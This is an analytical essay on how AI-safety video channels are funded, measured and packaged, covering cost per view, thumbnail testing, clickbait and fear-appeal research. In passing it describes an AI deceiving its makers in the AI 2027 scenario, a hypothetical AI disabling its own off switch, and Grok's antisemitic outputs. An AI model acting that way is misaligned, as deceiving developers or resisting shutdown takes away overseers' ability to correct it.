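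Dickens used the original data to recalculate the ranking in several ways. The table below shows each channel's views per dollar and a combined score. The combined score is the geometric mean of the channel's views per dollar and viewer-minutes per dollar, each relative to the average channel.

| Channel | Views per dollar | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| Trazzi's TikTok clips | 217 | 0.85 |
| AI in Context | 36 | 1.55 |
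| AI Species | 35 | 1.52 |
| Future of Life Institute podcast | 35 | 1.06 |
| Cognitive Revolution | 23 | 1.02 |
| The AI Risk Network | 8 | 0.46 |
| Robert Miles | 7 | 0.21 |
| The Inside View (Trazzi's YouTube channel) | 7 | 0.27 |
| Rational Animations | 5 | 0.16 |
| Doom Debates | 1 | 0.06 |

Trazzi's corrections would change both columns. With about a million views, the Future of Life Institute podcast would fall from 35 views per dollar to 2. With 160 viewer-minutes per dollar instead of 18, the TikTok clips' combined score would rise to about 2.4, even at Abramovitch's higher cost. The clips would then rank first on both measures.

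Doom Debates, Liron Shapira's show, came last in every version of the ranking Dickens tried. Shapira complained that a ranking based on first-year results would have put Nvidia near the bottom too. Abramovitch wouldn't count future growth, because many creators wanted him to include theirs and he expected their forecasts to be biased. This is a reasonable rule for judging past work, but a funder deciding what to fund next has to guess how much each project will grow.

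### Actions per view

Abramovitch said in the comments that what he really wanted to buy was thought, career changes, protests and letters to the government. In a post of his own a few days later, Trazzi argued that if people taking action is the goal, funders should count actions. He kept the three quality scores but replaced viewing time with the share of views that led someone to do what the video asked:

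Quality-adjusted views = views × audience × fidelity × alignment × actions per view

His main example is a Siliconversations video from 30 May 2025, "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You". The trick is to email your representatives using a tool built by ControlAI. The video led to over 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least one email per 40 views. Rational Animations also made a video with ControlAI, which got 1.4 million views. At the same rate, it would have produced 35,000 emails. After talking to people at both organizations, Trazzi believes it produced far fewer than the Siliconversations video, which would mean less than one email per 700 views.

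Trazzi thinks Siliconversations did better because emailing was the whole point of the video and the creator pushed it relentlessly. This is plausible, but Trazzi gives no email count for the Rational Animations video, and the request wasn't the only difference. Regular viewers of a small channel may be keener than the strangers who make up most of a large audience. Some people may also have emailed more than one representative, so fewer than 2,000 people may have sent the 2,000 emails. Nobody has shown what effect the emails had.

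Counting actions also favours easy requests. A video that persuades 1,000 people to spend 17 seconds on an email beats one that persuades ten people to change careers, unless someone decides how many emails a career change is worth. A video that asks for nothing scores zero, even if it changes many minds. *Writing Doom*, Suzy Shepherd's 27-minute film about superintelligence, has had about 500,000 views. One commenter didn't expect it to create researchers but thought it had probably made concern about AI more acceptable to the public, an effect that actions per view wouldn't measure.

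Trazzi admits his formula may be short-sighted, because a video might be the first step in a career change that takes years. He suggests comparing channels only with others that serve the same purpose, since an introductory clip and an interview for specialists are hard to rank against each other. Funders could then look for the weakest step between someone's first view and their joining the field. He also wants to reward neglected and original work, which would add two more subjective scores to the three he inherited.

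The choice of action matters as well. Another EA Forum contributor argues that people sign letters and donate more consistently after about 25 hours of engagement with AI safety, so a video should send viewers to an introductory course first. Emails are a reasonable measure for a campaign about a particular bill, because they are close to what the campaigner wants. A channel that hopes to bring engineers into the field would do better to count the viewers who finish a course, even if the data takes a year to collect.

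### What an hour of viewing costs

80,000 Hours has published detailed accounts of its first two long AI in Context videos. The first retells *AI 2027*, a scenario in which companies race to build superhuman AI. The second covers the July 2025 episode in which Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, called itself "MechaHitler". The team expected the first video to get 15,000 to 50,000 views, and it had 8.9 million by December 2025.

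| | AI 2027 | MechaHitler |
|---|---|---|
| Views | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Total cost, including staff time | about $160,000 | about $174,000 |
| Hours watched | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| Cost per hour watched | $0.11 | $0.42 |
| Cost per web-reading hour, if a viewing hour is worth 1/3 as much | $0.34 | $1.25 |
| The same, if a viewing hour is worth 1/300 as much | $34 | $125 |

80,000 Hours reports a cost of $0.39 an hour for the second video, but $174,000 divided by 419,000 hours is $0.42. The totals are also rough. The team assumed that the second video took about as much staff time as the first, around 450 hours, without asking people again. In September, it gave Abramovitch a figure of $126,000 for the first video, which would make the cost $0.09 an hour.

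The last two rows of the table matter more. To compare the videos with its other work, 80,000 Hours estimates the value of an hour of viewing relative to an hour of reading its website. Viewers are less likely to be the people it most wants to reach and probably pay less attention than readers, but most of them would never have found the organization otherwise. It thinks an hour of viewing could reasonably be valued at anywhere from 1/3 to 1/300 of an hour of reading, and says that even at 1/300 the cost is towards the lower end for programmes it thinks worthwhile.

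That range spans a factor of 100, while the two videos' costs per hour differ by less than a factor of four. So finding out what an hour of viewing is worth would help a funder far more than finding a cheaper studio. The two videos also show that one hit is a poor guide to how the next video will do. Messinger, who helps to run the channel, warned in September that its next video would probably do less well. MechaHitler got less than a third as many views as the earlier video, though it had been out for three months less.

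The videos brought the channel about 247,000 new subscribers, and 97.3% of people who rated the first one liked it. These numbers show that viewers enjoyed the videos, but not that they did anything afterwards. A reader from Animal Charity Evaluators asked what the team was trying to achieve and how it would know. Messinger replied that "we don't yet have an end metric we've figured out", so the team didn't know how much impact it was having. She hoped to have an answer within one or two quarters. The reader had a similar problem, because people in animal welfare keep calling for more documentaries without clear evidence that documentaries help animals cost-effectively.

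### Whether videos change minds

Surveys can measure a video's effect more directly than watch time can. The most convincing survey would randomly assign people to watch either a video about AI risk or an unrelated one, then ask both groups the same questions. Nobody seems to have published such a test of an AI risk video.

The nearest evidence comes from the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to inform the public about existential risks. It surveys people's views before and after showing them an article or video. *Paper Summary* describes its first study, which covered the American and Dutch public. The items included a video of Elon Musk with "LAST WARNING" in its title. Awareness of the risk rose, but support for military involvement in AI development did not.

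The group's founder, commenting on Abramovitch's post, said that on average 22% of participants came to see AI as an existential risk and still held that view later. He estimated that the group's media work had persuaded 1.8 million people. This figure depends on audience estimates, mostly from circulation numbers, which he said may be too high.

In a later survey, the group measured concern on a scale from 0 to 10. Concern rose by an average of 1.3 points after items from CNBC and *Time*. A Fox News article raised it by 0.9 points and the video version by 0.7, so video had no obvious advantage there.

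There was no comparison group, so some of these gains may come from the survey itself. Someone who is asked whether AI could wipe out humanity, both before and after reading that it could, can guess which answer the researchers expect. Survey participants also agree to read or watch what they are shown, whereas the average YouTube view of the AI 2027 video lasted for 29% of its length. Applying a 22% conversion rate to a view count would therefore exaggerate the effect, probably by a lot.

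*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) has the same weakness. It reports on 89 people who attended a talk and discussion at Harvard. One of its authors is Nate Soares of MIRI, who wants people to take the risk more seriously. The median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe, if AI development continued unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. People who knew less about the subject beforehand tended to change their estimates more, which is encouraging for anyone trying to reach newcomers. But with a median estimate of 50% before the talk, this audience was already alarmed, and people who spend an evening at a talk differ from people scrolling past a thumbnail.

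Randomized experiments on other subjects suggest that video has less of a persuasive advantage over text than people often assume. In *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text*, Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues compared political videos with text in two large experiments. People who saw the video were more likely to believe that the event in it had happened, but the additional effect on their attitudes and intentions was small. In *Let's Get Reel*, an experiment on foreign policy, an AI-generated video changed people's policy views no more than a long plain text did, and both did better than a short text. These results slightly weaken the case for funding expensive videos. But the participants had to read the text, which few people scrolling through YouTube would choose to do, so video may still persuade more people even if it is no more persuasive per person.

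A change in attitude may not lead to action, either. In experiments on persuasion by AI systems, the AI raised the share of people who signed a petition by 19.7 percentage points, but the researchers found no evidence that its effects on attitudes and behaviour were correlated. Giving people information changed their attitudes, but there was no evidence that it changed what they did. If AI risk videos work similarly, an explainer could improve viewers' answers in an opinion survey but prompt no emails, and Siliconversations could prompt thousands of emails without teaching viewers much.

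Some critics think this gap has already appeared. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, and two partners, claims that communication centred on existential risk has not produced sustained mobilization. That claim dates from late 2025, before attention surged in the summer of 2026, and the surge hasn't yet lasted long enough to count as sustained. The paper's full version is more hopeful about film. It cites *The Day After*, a 1983 drama about nuclear war, and *Blackfish*, a 2013 documentary about captive killer whales, as films that made the public care more about an issue and act on it.

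A proper test would not be hard to design. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) randomly assigned AI experts to read either one of three warnings about technology or a WIRED article about AI that doesn't mention existential risk. All participants in such a study read something about technology and expect questions afterwards, so a difference between the groups is more likely to come from the warning. A funder could run the same kind of study with videos and question participants again a month later.

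The test needs enough participants. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, a registered survey experiment, plans to recruit 1,500 people, with 250 in each main group. If opinion starts out evenly split, groups of that size can reliably detect a difference of about 12 percentage points but would usually miss a difference of 5 points, which takes roughly 1,600 people per group to detect. At $10 per participant, a two-group test of that size would cost $32,000, a fifth of what 80,000 Hours spent on the AI 2027 video.

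## Choosing titles and thumbnails

A video's title and thumbnail are much easier to test than its effect on people's views, which a funder can measure only by surveying hundreds or thousands of people. YouTube's built-in A/B test shows different thumbnails to different viewers and reports which one is doing best, and AI in Context uses it constantly. 80,000 Hours called repeated changes to titles and thumbnails "crucial" to the success of the AI 2027 video, and the channel now tries to launch videos midweek so that staff have time to make those changes.

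### How AI in Context tests thumbnails

The 80,000 Hours channel launches each video with a few thumbnails its staff like and tests them against one another. It then keeps making new ones, and can end up with dozens for a single video. In a post about its methods, 80,000 Hours estimates that it made two of its three winning thumbnails, and possibly all three, after launch. So even professional thumbnail designers struggle to predict which one will win.

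If a thumbnail does well, the designers make more like it. If views are low or nothing stands out, they try something quite different. They also change titles, but usually not at the same time as thumbnails, so that they can tell which change made the difference.

Each test runs for about six hours. Someone checks the results almost continuously for the first few days, although YouTube updates them only every half hour or so. The numbers often change a lot between the third hour and the sixth, then settle. A channel with fewer viewers would presumably need longer tests. If a thumbnail is clearly failing, the team drops it without waiting for statistical significance, the usual standard for ruling out chance. When few people are watching and a test isn't informative, the team sometimes stops testing and leaves the best thumbnail up while YouTube looks for the right audience.

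Large text has done well, and graphs have done surprisingly well. The host's face or a quotation from an admiring comment sometimes helps. Lurid wording such as "dark reign" has not reliably beaten plainer wording. The team sees the curiosity gap, in which a title withholds an answer so that people click to find it, as one approach among several.

Before launch, the team once ran the thumbnails as paid adverts to choose the best ones, but the results were a poor guide to how the thumbnails performed afterwards. One attempt is weak evidence, but there is some reason to expect the same problem again, because people who see an advert may differ from the people YouTube would recommend the video to.

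A good title and thumbnail don't guarantee a large audience. MechaHitler had a higher click-through rate than AI 2027, and its viewers watched a larger share of it, but it got far fewer views. 80,000 Hours suspects that people shared it less. About 4% of AI 2027's traffic came from outside YouTube, compared with 1.1% of MechaHitler's.

### Why the winner may not be better

Suppose a channel makes 20 equally good thumbnails, so that 4% of people click on each. Each gets 2,500 impressions, which should produce 100 clicks. By chance, the luckiest of the 20 will typically get about 118 clicks, a rate of 4.7%. The creator will think this thumbnail is 18% better than average. Once everybody sees it, its rate will fall back to 4%.

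Stopping a test early causes a related problem. A creator who gets updates every half hour can check the results 12 times in six hours. If two thumbnails are equally good and the creator checks only once, at the end, a standard significance test will produce a false winner 5% of the time. If the creator checks every update and stops at the first significant difference, the rate of false winners rises to about 20%.

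A channel needs about 40,000 impressions per thumbnail to reliably tell a 4% click-through rate from a 4.4% one. A video with millions of views reaches that number quickly, but a new channel with 10,000 impressions a week would need two months for one comparison.

These mistakes are often harmless, since it makes no difference which of two equally good thumbnails a creator picks. Dropping a good thumbnail after an unlucky first hour does more harm. The larger risk is that creators turn lucky results into rules. AI in Context may be right about graphs, but its belief rests on a handful of videos, and other creators who read the post may copy it. A simple precaution is to test the winner against the runner-up again with new viewers.

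The audience also changes while the team is testing. 80,000 Hours announced the AI 2027 video in a newsletter to 500,000 people, so many early viewers already knew the organization. The click-through rate later rose, which the team took as a sign that YouTube was showing the video to people who liked it even more. But the team was also replacing thumbnails and titles then, and better ones would also have raised the rate.

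### Which words win clicks

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by pooling thousands of tests. The best-known collection comes from Upworthy, a website founded in 2012 and famous for headlines such as "You'll Never Believe What Happened Next". Its editors often wrote 25 headlines for a story, chose a few, and showed them to visitors at random.

In *Negativity drives online news consumption* (2023), Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues analysed 12,448 of these experiments, covering 53,699 headlines and 205 million impressions. They registered their hypotheses before seeing the data. In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each additional negative word raised the click-through rate by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by 1%. These are relative changes. The average rate was 1.39%, so one more negative word would bring it to about 1.42%, or 32 extra clicks per 100,000 impressions.

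The researchers also expected words expressing fear and anger to attract clicks. Headlines with more fear words got slightly fewer clicks, those with more sad words got slightly more, and the result for anger was inconclusive. This is evidence against assuming that a frightening title will do better, but Upworthy promoted itself as a source of positive news, and its readers may have been unusually easy to put off. Robertson and colleagues also point out that people click in private but share in public, so fear may increase sharing more than clicks.

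Two headlines for the same story could differ by much more than 2.3%. For one story about a girl and some cartoons, a headline ending "But It Still Crushed Me" had a click-through rate of 1.10%, while one containing "Something Incredibly Troubling" had 0.66%. Part of a gap like this is luck, because the average headline got only about 52 clicks, and chance alone commonly moves a number that small by 14%. Upworthy would have needed about two million impressions per headline to detect the effect of a single negative word in one test, so an AI safety channel is unlikely to discover such an effect from its own thumbnails.

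*Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption*, a preprint that also uses Upworthy's tests, reports a larger effect, a 9.9% increase in click rate for headlines that combined negative language with a mention of a social group. A communicator could apply this by writing titles for parents, for example, or for one political party. Titles for one party would not be worth the extra clicks to a campaign that needs votes from both sides.

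The familiar marks of clickbait don't guarantee clicks, either. Le and Lee note that people don't reliably click more often on headlines that software classifies as clickbait based on features such as lists and questions. Upworthy had more than 80 million visitors a month less than two years after it began, but its success didn't last. In November 2013 Facebook started to demote stories that people quickly abandoned, and a year later Upworthy had 20 million monthly visitors. One of its founders later apologized for having unleashed "a monster".

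### Whether clickbait costs credibility

A title can win clicks and still make people trust the channel less. In most experiments on news headlines, the loss of trust was small or too small to detect.

*Aggregation, clickbait and their effect on perceptions of journalistic credibility and quality*, by Molyneux and Coddington, reports an experiment in which 483 participants read the same news stories under different headlines. One story was about a man who fired corncobs at his neighbour's house from a potato gun. Some participants saw a headline that stated this, while others saw "You won't believe what this man shot at his neighbor's house". The other story was about a 12-year-old university student. On a five-point scale, the clickbait headlines lowered the stories' credibility ratings by 0.05 and 0.06 points, which could easily be chance. Quality ratings fell by 0.09 and 0.11 points, and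 only the larger drop was statistically significant. Bad writing did far more damage. When the researchers deliberately made another article badly written, its credibility rating fell by 0.25 points and its quality rating by 0.27.

Other writers have overstated this result. *Clickbait Spoiling via Question Answering and Passage Retrieval* (2022), a paper about software that reveals the answer a clickbait headline withholds, cites the experiment as evidence that clickbait lowers the credibility of news publishers. But Molyneux and Coddington hid the publisher's name from participants, so the experiment measured what people thought of an article, not its publisher.

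Munger, Luca and colleagues (2020), in *The (Null) Effects of Clickbait Headlines on Polarization, Trust, and Learning*, found no effect of clickbait headlines on trust in the media or on how much people remembered. According to a 2019 draft of the paper, participants read an article on employment figures under either a plain headline, such as "Trump economic policies working", or a version that began "Democrats won't like this economic news". The researchers had complete data from 1,608 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, and 1,303 recruited through an eye-catching Facebook advert. In the Facebook group, 31% dropped out when asked to open the article, which weakens that half of the study. The survey also asked about trust in online media as a whole, which a single headline is unlikely to change.

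Some kinds of clickbait do seem to put people off. The Engaging News Project's *Clickbait Headlines* experiment tested plain headlines, question headlines and headlines that withhold information on 2,057 American adults. Molyneux and Coddington report that question headlines made people feel more negative about the article, but withholding information had no effect. (YouTube's own model title, "Why Is Your Coffee So Expensive?", is a question.) Molyneux and Coddington also report that a follow-up by the Engaging News Project researchers found that headlines written to provoke outrage made the source less credible. In Kaushal and Vemuri's study, 200 American and Indian participants chose which articles to read and found news items with clickbait headlines less credible.

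These experiments measure reactions to one or two headlines, whereas a subscriber might see a channel's titles every week for years. Small annoyances could add up, or people could get used to them. The draft by Munger and colleagues repeats a story that another researcher heard from editors at The Washington Post. Headlines chosen for maximum clicks reportedly lowered the newspaper's traffic, because they put off the readers most likely to go on to a second or third article. This is hearsay, but an A/B test would miss such damage because it covers one video and ends after a few hours.

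### Two titles that promise a lot

Siliconversations' "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You" has most of the features of clickbait: a number, a secret trick and a threat to the viewer's life. The video delivers the trick, which is to send a quick email to one's representatives. The emails that followed suggest many viewers didn't feel cheated.

The weaker part is "Could Stop AI From Killing You". One email is very unlikely to change a law, and the law might not prevent a disaster. The word "could" keeps the title literally true, but only in the sense that a lottery ticket could pay off your mortgage. Thousands of emails have a better chance, so a title about a campaign would be fairer. The exaggeration seems mild for a comic channel, and viewers can see that they are only sending an email.

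Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a harder case because the title isn't a joke. The book's full claim is that everyone will die if anyone builds an artificial superintelligence, meaning an AI system capable of defeating humanity, with anything like current techniques and understanding.

On LessWrong, *The title is reasonable* answers three complaints about Yudkowsky and Soares's book: that its title exaggerates, that they are wildly overconfident and will damage everyone's credibility, and that the most extreme views will crowd out more careful ones. The post dismisses the first complaint because they have argued for years that the title is literally true. The writer is less confident than they are, but denies that they made obvious errors in reasoning, and is most sympathetic to the worry about crowding out. The post also quotes the book's online FAQ, where Yudkowsky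 and Soares explain that they don't mean to express complete certainty and compare the title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison.

This defence rebuts the accusation of dishonesty. The poison comparison is less convincing, because two people choosing a book title have time to include conditions, unlike someone shouting a warning to a friend.

*I enjoyed most of IABIED*, a review of the book, makes the most precise criticism. The reviewer is sympathetic to the claim with its conditions, but objects that the book keeps switching between that claim and the unconditional one. By the time anyone can build superintelligence, researchers may have years of experience with powerful AI systems that misbehave. The unconditional claim requires that this experience not make enough difference, and the reviewer thinks the book barely argues for that. The reviewer still recommends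 the book to the general public.

Mechanize's *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* makes a different complaint, that the title leads readers to expect evidence that everyone would die, but they will find parables instead. Mechanize is an AI company, so it has an interest in the book being wrong, but it is fair to ask whether any book with a bold title supports it. That question is separate from whether the title is true. *The statement IABIED is true* defends the title by arguing that people who find the book unconvincing shouldn't reject the title for that reason alone.

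*Would it have been better to use a title that fewer people* considers whether a milder title, something like "everyone loses", would have been better because more allies could have endorsed it, and concludes "maybe". The blunt camp and the cautious camp each think the message they sincerely believe is also better public relations, as Scott Alexander notes in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, so at least one of them must be wrong about some audience.

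The title accurately conveys what Yudkowsky and Soares believe, so it isn't deceptive, but it leaves out an important condition. Someone who accepts the claim without that condition should want nobody ever to build superintelligence, while someone who accepts it with the condition might want to wait until researchers understand superintelligence much better.

### A test for misleading packaging

Creators are bad judges of their own titles because they already know what the video contains. A better test is to show the title and thumbnail to ten people who don't know, ask each to write down what they expect the video to show and how firmly, and then compare their answers with the script.

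*Investigating Differences in Crowdsourced News Credibility Assessment* (2020) gave people rating news articles a list of ways a title can misrepresent its article: being about a different topic, emphasizing different information, containing little information, taking a different stance, or overstating or understating the conclusions. Video titles can have the same faults. The thumbnail has to be checked too, because a graph that fits on one rarely has a readable axis, and a line that shoots upwards implies rapid growth.

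Testing a title on ten people will usually reveal a common misunderstanding. If a fifth of all viewers would misread the title, there is an 89% chance that at least one of the ten will. But ten people are too few to tell whether 5% or 15% of viewers would misread it.

For the made-up video about an AI system that occasionally disabled its off switch, the title "This AI Has Escaped and Nobody Can Turn It Off" would fail this test, while "Why Did This AI Disable Its Own Off Switch?" would pass.

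But a title can pass this test and still mislead most of the people who see it, because most of them never hear the video's explanation. At a click-through rate of 4%, 96 of every 100 impressions end without a click. News readers behave similarly. *Exaggerated and Questioning Clickbait Headlines and Their Influence on Media Learning* notes that most of them spend more time on headlines than on articles.

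So the ten people should also be asked what they would believe about AI if they never watched the video. Many would answer that an AI system disabled its off switch, and some would assume that it always does. "Why Does This AI Sometimes Disable Its Off Switch?" corrects that assumption by including the word "sometimes". People who see only "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" learn the book's conclusion without its condition. People who scroll past the 17-second trick learn that AI might kill them, but not that they can write to a politician about it.

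No title has room for every qualification, and many people who scroll past a video will forget it within a minute. A title can reasonably leave out a detail that wouldn't change what anyone believes or does. But leaving out the word "sometimes" would change what people believe or do, so it belongs in the title even if fewer people click.

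## Using fear and storytelling

A title can bring someone to a video, but the opening minute and the story after it affect whether they stay and how they feel afterward. AI in Context's first two long videos are useful to compare because the same small team made both within a few months, but one is about an imagined future and the other is about something that had already happened.

### An imagined disaster and a real one

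Aric Floyd, a former actor, hosts the channel AI in Context. His video *We're not ready for superintelligence* (Floyd, 2025) retells the AI 2027 scenario, which mixes forecasts with fiction. The story can end in human extinction or, in the better outcome, in an unprecedented concentration of power. According to the channel's launch announcement, *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context*, the team wanted to convey that superintelligence is plausible, might come soon, might shape the following decades and is not on track to go well. The video came out on 9 July 2025, by coincidence the day after Grok's "MechaHitler" episode.

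The second video, 80,000 Hours' *MechaHitler*, opens with Floyd announcing that Elon Musk's AI had a "full-scale Nazi meltdown" for 16 hours and that nobody at xAI could explain it. Newsreaders confirm the story. Floyd promises details he hasn't seen reported elsewhere, then says that nobody knows how to control AI systems reliably. Geoffrey Hinton appears and puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10% to 20%. Musk promises to build AI faster, though he once compared building it to "summoning the demon".

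The rest is a detective story in ten chapters. Late one Monday night, an engineer at xAI accidentally switches on an old set of instructions for Grok, and no one notices. Floyd pauses the story to explain how companies train a chatbot and what a system prompt is (the standing instructions a company gives it), because viewers need this to understand what went wrong. In the fourth chapter he says he is less worried about chatbots using bad words than about AI agents, which act in the world rather than just talk. He fears they will be as vulnerable to a misclick or a crowd of trolls as Grok was. He also includes two earlier chatbots that misbehaved, Microsoft's Tay in 2016 and Bing's Sydney in 2023, which makes Grok look like part of a pattern.

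The video's opening slightly overstates the story. By the video's own timeline, the faulty instructions ran for about 16 hours, but the antisemitic posts it describes appeared over about seven, from around 8 a.m. in California until xAI turned off Grok's replies at 3:13 p.m. Viewers who leave after a minute have heard that an AI went rogue, but not about the engineer's mistake. Floyd points out that Grok was inconsistent that day, praising Hitler in one reply and condemning him in the next, and that the scandalous replies were the ones that spread. Frightening openings may also spread more than dull ones.

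| | AI 2027 | MechaHitler |
|---|---|---|
| Views by December 2025 | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Average share of the video watched | 29% | 35% |
| Likes per 100 views | 4.1 | 5.8 |
| Comments per 1,000 views | 3.9 | 5.4 |
| New subscribers per 100 views | 2.2 | 1.9 |

MechaHitler reached fewer people but seems to have pleased them at least as much. The difference in the share watched is uncertain. Dividing the total hours by the number of views gives a little over nine minutes for each video, while one reader used the percentages to estimate about 10 minutes for the first and 13.5 for the second.

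### What the makers think worked

The team offers many guesses about why the first video succeeded, including a strong hook, a story that people can sit back and follow, emotional weight at the end, a charming host who understands the subject, and a cinematic look. The look was partly an accident, because the team had planned something closer to an ordinary explainer but its producer came from the film world. The team suspects that the story in MechaHitler trails off in the second half without much of an emotional climax, and that a new channel's second video is less exciting than its first.

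Some of these guesses conflict. The team blames a story that trails off, but it also lists "a completely satisfying arc" among things that probably matter less. The two videos differ in subject, story, novelty and length, so nobody can tell which difference mattered.

Videos about AI 2027 may do well more because of their subject than because of how they are made. A BBC World Service video about the scenario was an unusual hit for the BBC, and one by the YouTuber Mithuna Yoganathan did 8.1 times as well as her average. If the scenario attracts viewers regardless of who makes the video, a funder who pays for the same lighting and the same kind of hook on another subject may get a smaller audience.

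Commenters on both videos complained of fear-mongering. On the first, they also called the scenario too speculative, disliked its framing of a contest between the US and China, and doubted that language models could ever become superintelligent. On the second, some thought Floyd was too soft on Musk and others too hard. *Superintelligence?*, a critique on a University of Texas computer science page, describes the first video as important but "wildly speculative" and a little too dramatic.

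Nearly everyone who rated the first video liked it, but people who find a video ridiculous often close it without rating. One effective altruist showed the first video to some acquaintances, who dismissed the channel as more AI hype and doom.

Another critic thought the video left out caveats that viewers needed. The scenario relies heavily on its authors' own judgments, and many experts disagreed with its assumptions. In a 2025 survey, 76% of AI experts thought that existing approaches were unlikely to scale to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most tasks. AI has improved a great deal since then, so the survey is weak evidence about who was right, but it shows that the scenario was contested when the video came out. The scenario's authors also argued that 2027 was a plausible year for superintelligence to arrive, not that it was their median date, and a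 story with a year in its name can easily obscure that difference.

### Whether a story can make an argument

Matt Reardon, a critic within effective altruism, objected that the AI 2027 video doesn't make an argument. A scene in which an AI deceives its makers can show what a disaster would look like without giving viewers any reason to expect one. They would also need to know why training might produce an AI with goals its makers didn't intend, and why the makers might fail to notice in time. Without those reasons, someone who believes the story because it was gripping can't answer a friend who dismisses it as fiction.

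Reardon thought MechaHitler did better. Its obvious advantage is that it starts with an event viewers can look up and builds its argument from there. 80,000 Hours' post on the video, *The day Elon Musk’s AI became a Nazi*, says the team hoped to teach ways of thinking about AI, such as watching trends and considering the incentives of the whole industry.

According to *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context*, the team chose a story for its first video because it wanted something that strangers would watch before they trusted the channel. It thought a video on why AI might pose an existential risk would depend more on existing trust. A commenter had the opposite intuition, that a specific set of predictions requires more trust than an abstract model with its assumptions spelled out.

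They seem to mean different kinds of trust. Viewers need little trust to start watching a story, but a lot to believe that it is a forecast. With a lecture, they have to trust that the next half hour will be worth their time, but they can then check the steps of the argument themselves.

Detail makes this worse because it makes a forecast easier to picture but less likely to come true. If a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones do, the chance that all ten happen is only 11%. The overall risk of the disaster could be much higher, since other paths might lead to it, but a film has time to show only one or two.

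The best reply to Reardon is that some people dismiss the risk because they can't imagine how disaster would happen. Showing them one believable sequence of events addresses that doubt, even if the sequence is improbable. But this argues only that disaster is possible. Reardon's objection still holds for viewers who stop after the nine-minute video, because they won't learn the reasons for thinking disaster is likely. Those who read further may.

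The team came to a similar view. It said its first two videos had addressed the central message only indirectly, and that it wanted to go through a whole argument at least once. In early 2026 it released a third long video, based on Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Floyd interviewed Soares for five hours and also spoke to people with other views of the book, including a sitting congressman and a former AI adviser to Donald Trump. The team aimed to say where it disagreed with the book.

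The video still dramatized the book's fictional scenario, and the two aims interfered with each other. One commenter feared it was too technical for a general audience. Another couldn't tell why the AI in the story behaved as it did, which the argument has to explain.

### What research says about fear

Psychologists have been testing frightening messages for more than six decades, mostly in health campaigns. Kim Witte's extended parallel process model, published in 1992, is one of the best-known theories. It holds that people who see such a message first judge how bad the threat would be and how likely it is to affect them. If the threat seems minor or unlikely, they ignore it. If it seems serious, they ask whether they can do what the message recommends (self-efficacy) and whether doing it would help (response efficacy). People who answer yes to both try to control the danger, for example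 by booking a cancer screening. The others try to control their fear instead, by changing the subject, denying the threat or dismissing the messenger.

AI risk communicators struggle most to convince people that the recommended action will work (response efficacy). Quitting helps a smoker's lungs even if nobody else quits, but one email to a politician achieves little unless many other people write too.

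*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) pooled the results of 127 articles, with 248 separate samples and 27,372 participants. Frightening messages moved people's attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by an average of 0.29 standard deviations. This means a typical person who got the frightening message ended up more persuaded than about 61% of the comparison group. The effect is modest, but it would still be useful to a campaign that reaches millions of people.

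Frightening messages worked better when they told people that they could act or that acting would help. This supports Witte's advice to include a workable response. Messages without such a statement didn't backfire on average, so the research doesn't support the stronger concern that fear alone has the opposite of its intended effect.

Results vary a lot between experiments. In Wong and Cappella's experiment on smoking, a greater threat had no effect on people's intentions when the message offered little efficacy (−0.01 standard deviations, 277 people) and a large effect when it offered more (0.81, 278 people). In Ordoñana and colleagues' much smaller experiment, the threat worked about equally well with an efficacy message (0.52) and without one (0.59).

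Long videos that leave their advice until the end can lose most viewers before they reach it. The last of MechaHitler's ten chapters is called "what can we do?" If people watched 35% of the video on average, at most 39% of views can have reached the final tenth, and the true figure is probably much lower. So most viewers heard about the threat but not what to do about it. Moving one sentence of advice into the first few minutes would be easy.

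Tannenbaum and colleagues also found that fear worked better when the message asked for something people do once, such as getting vaccinated, than for something they must keep doing, such as exercising. That favours using fear to ask for an email rather than a career change. They found no sign that very frightening messages do worse than moderately frightening ones, and only partial support for their doing better. They also found little support for a theory that mentioning death has special effects. A communicator therefore has no clear reason to avoid the word "die", but can't assume that adding it will help.

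These results don't apply straightforwardly to AI. Most of the experiments dealt with dangers that scientists agree on, and many measured people's reactions on the same day. Only 71 of the 248 studies measured how afraid people were. Co-author Dolores Albarracín said in a press release, published by Medical Xpress as *Fear-based appeals effective at changing attitudes, behaviors after all* (2015), that the studies compared more and less frightening messages, not frightened and calm people. She advised against relying on fear alone and thought that teaching people the skills to change their behaviour would usually work better.

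Two of the pooled experiments are relevant to Reardon's complaint. Meijnders and colleagues combined frightening messages about environmental risks with either strong or weak arguments. In one experiment, fear helped when the arguments were strong (0.47) and hurt when they were weak (−0.27). In the other, it helped equally with both kinds of argument. Each result comes from only 40 or 54 people, so these findings are little more than a reason to test the combination on AI messages.

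In a much larger experiment on climate change, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) tested 11 short interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Gloomy material that aroused negative emotions increased people's willingness to share climate information by 12.1%, more than any other intervention. But none of the interventions increased the amount of work people did on a tedious task that paid for real trees, and several reduced it. Effects on belief and policy support were small, at most 2.3% and 2.6%.

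The climate result suggests that shares may be a poor measure of whether a video moves people to act. AI in Context thinks people shared its AI 2027 video more than its MechaHitler video, and fear could have contributed to that without making anyone more likely to act. The comparison has limits, because most people had already made up their minds about climate change, whereas many of Floyd's viewers were probably hearing about superintelligence for the first time, so their beliefs may be easier to change.

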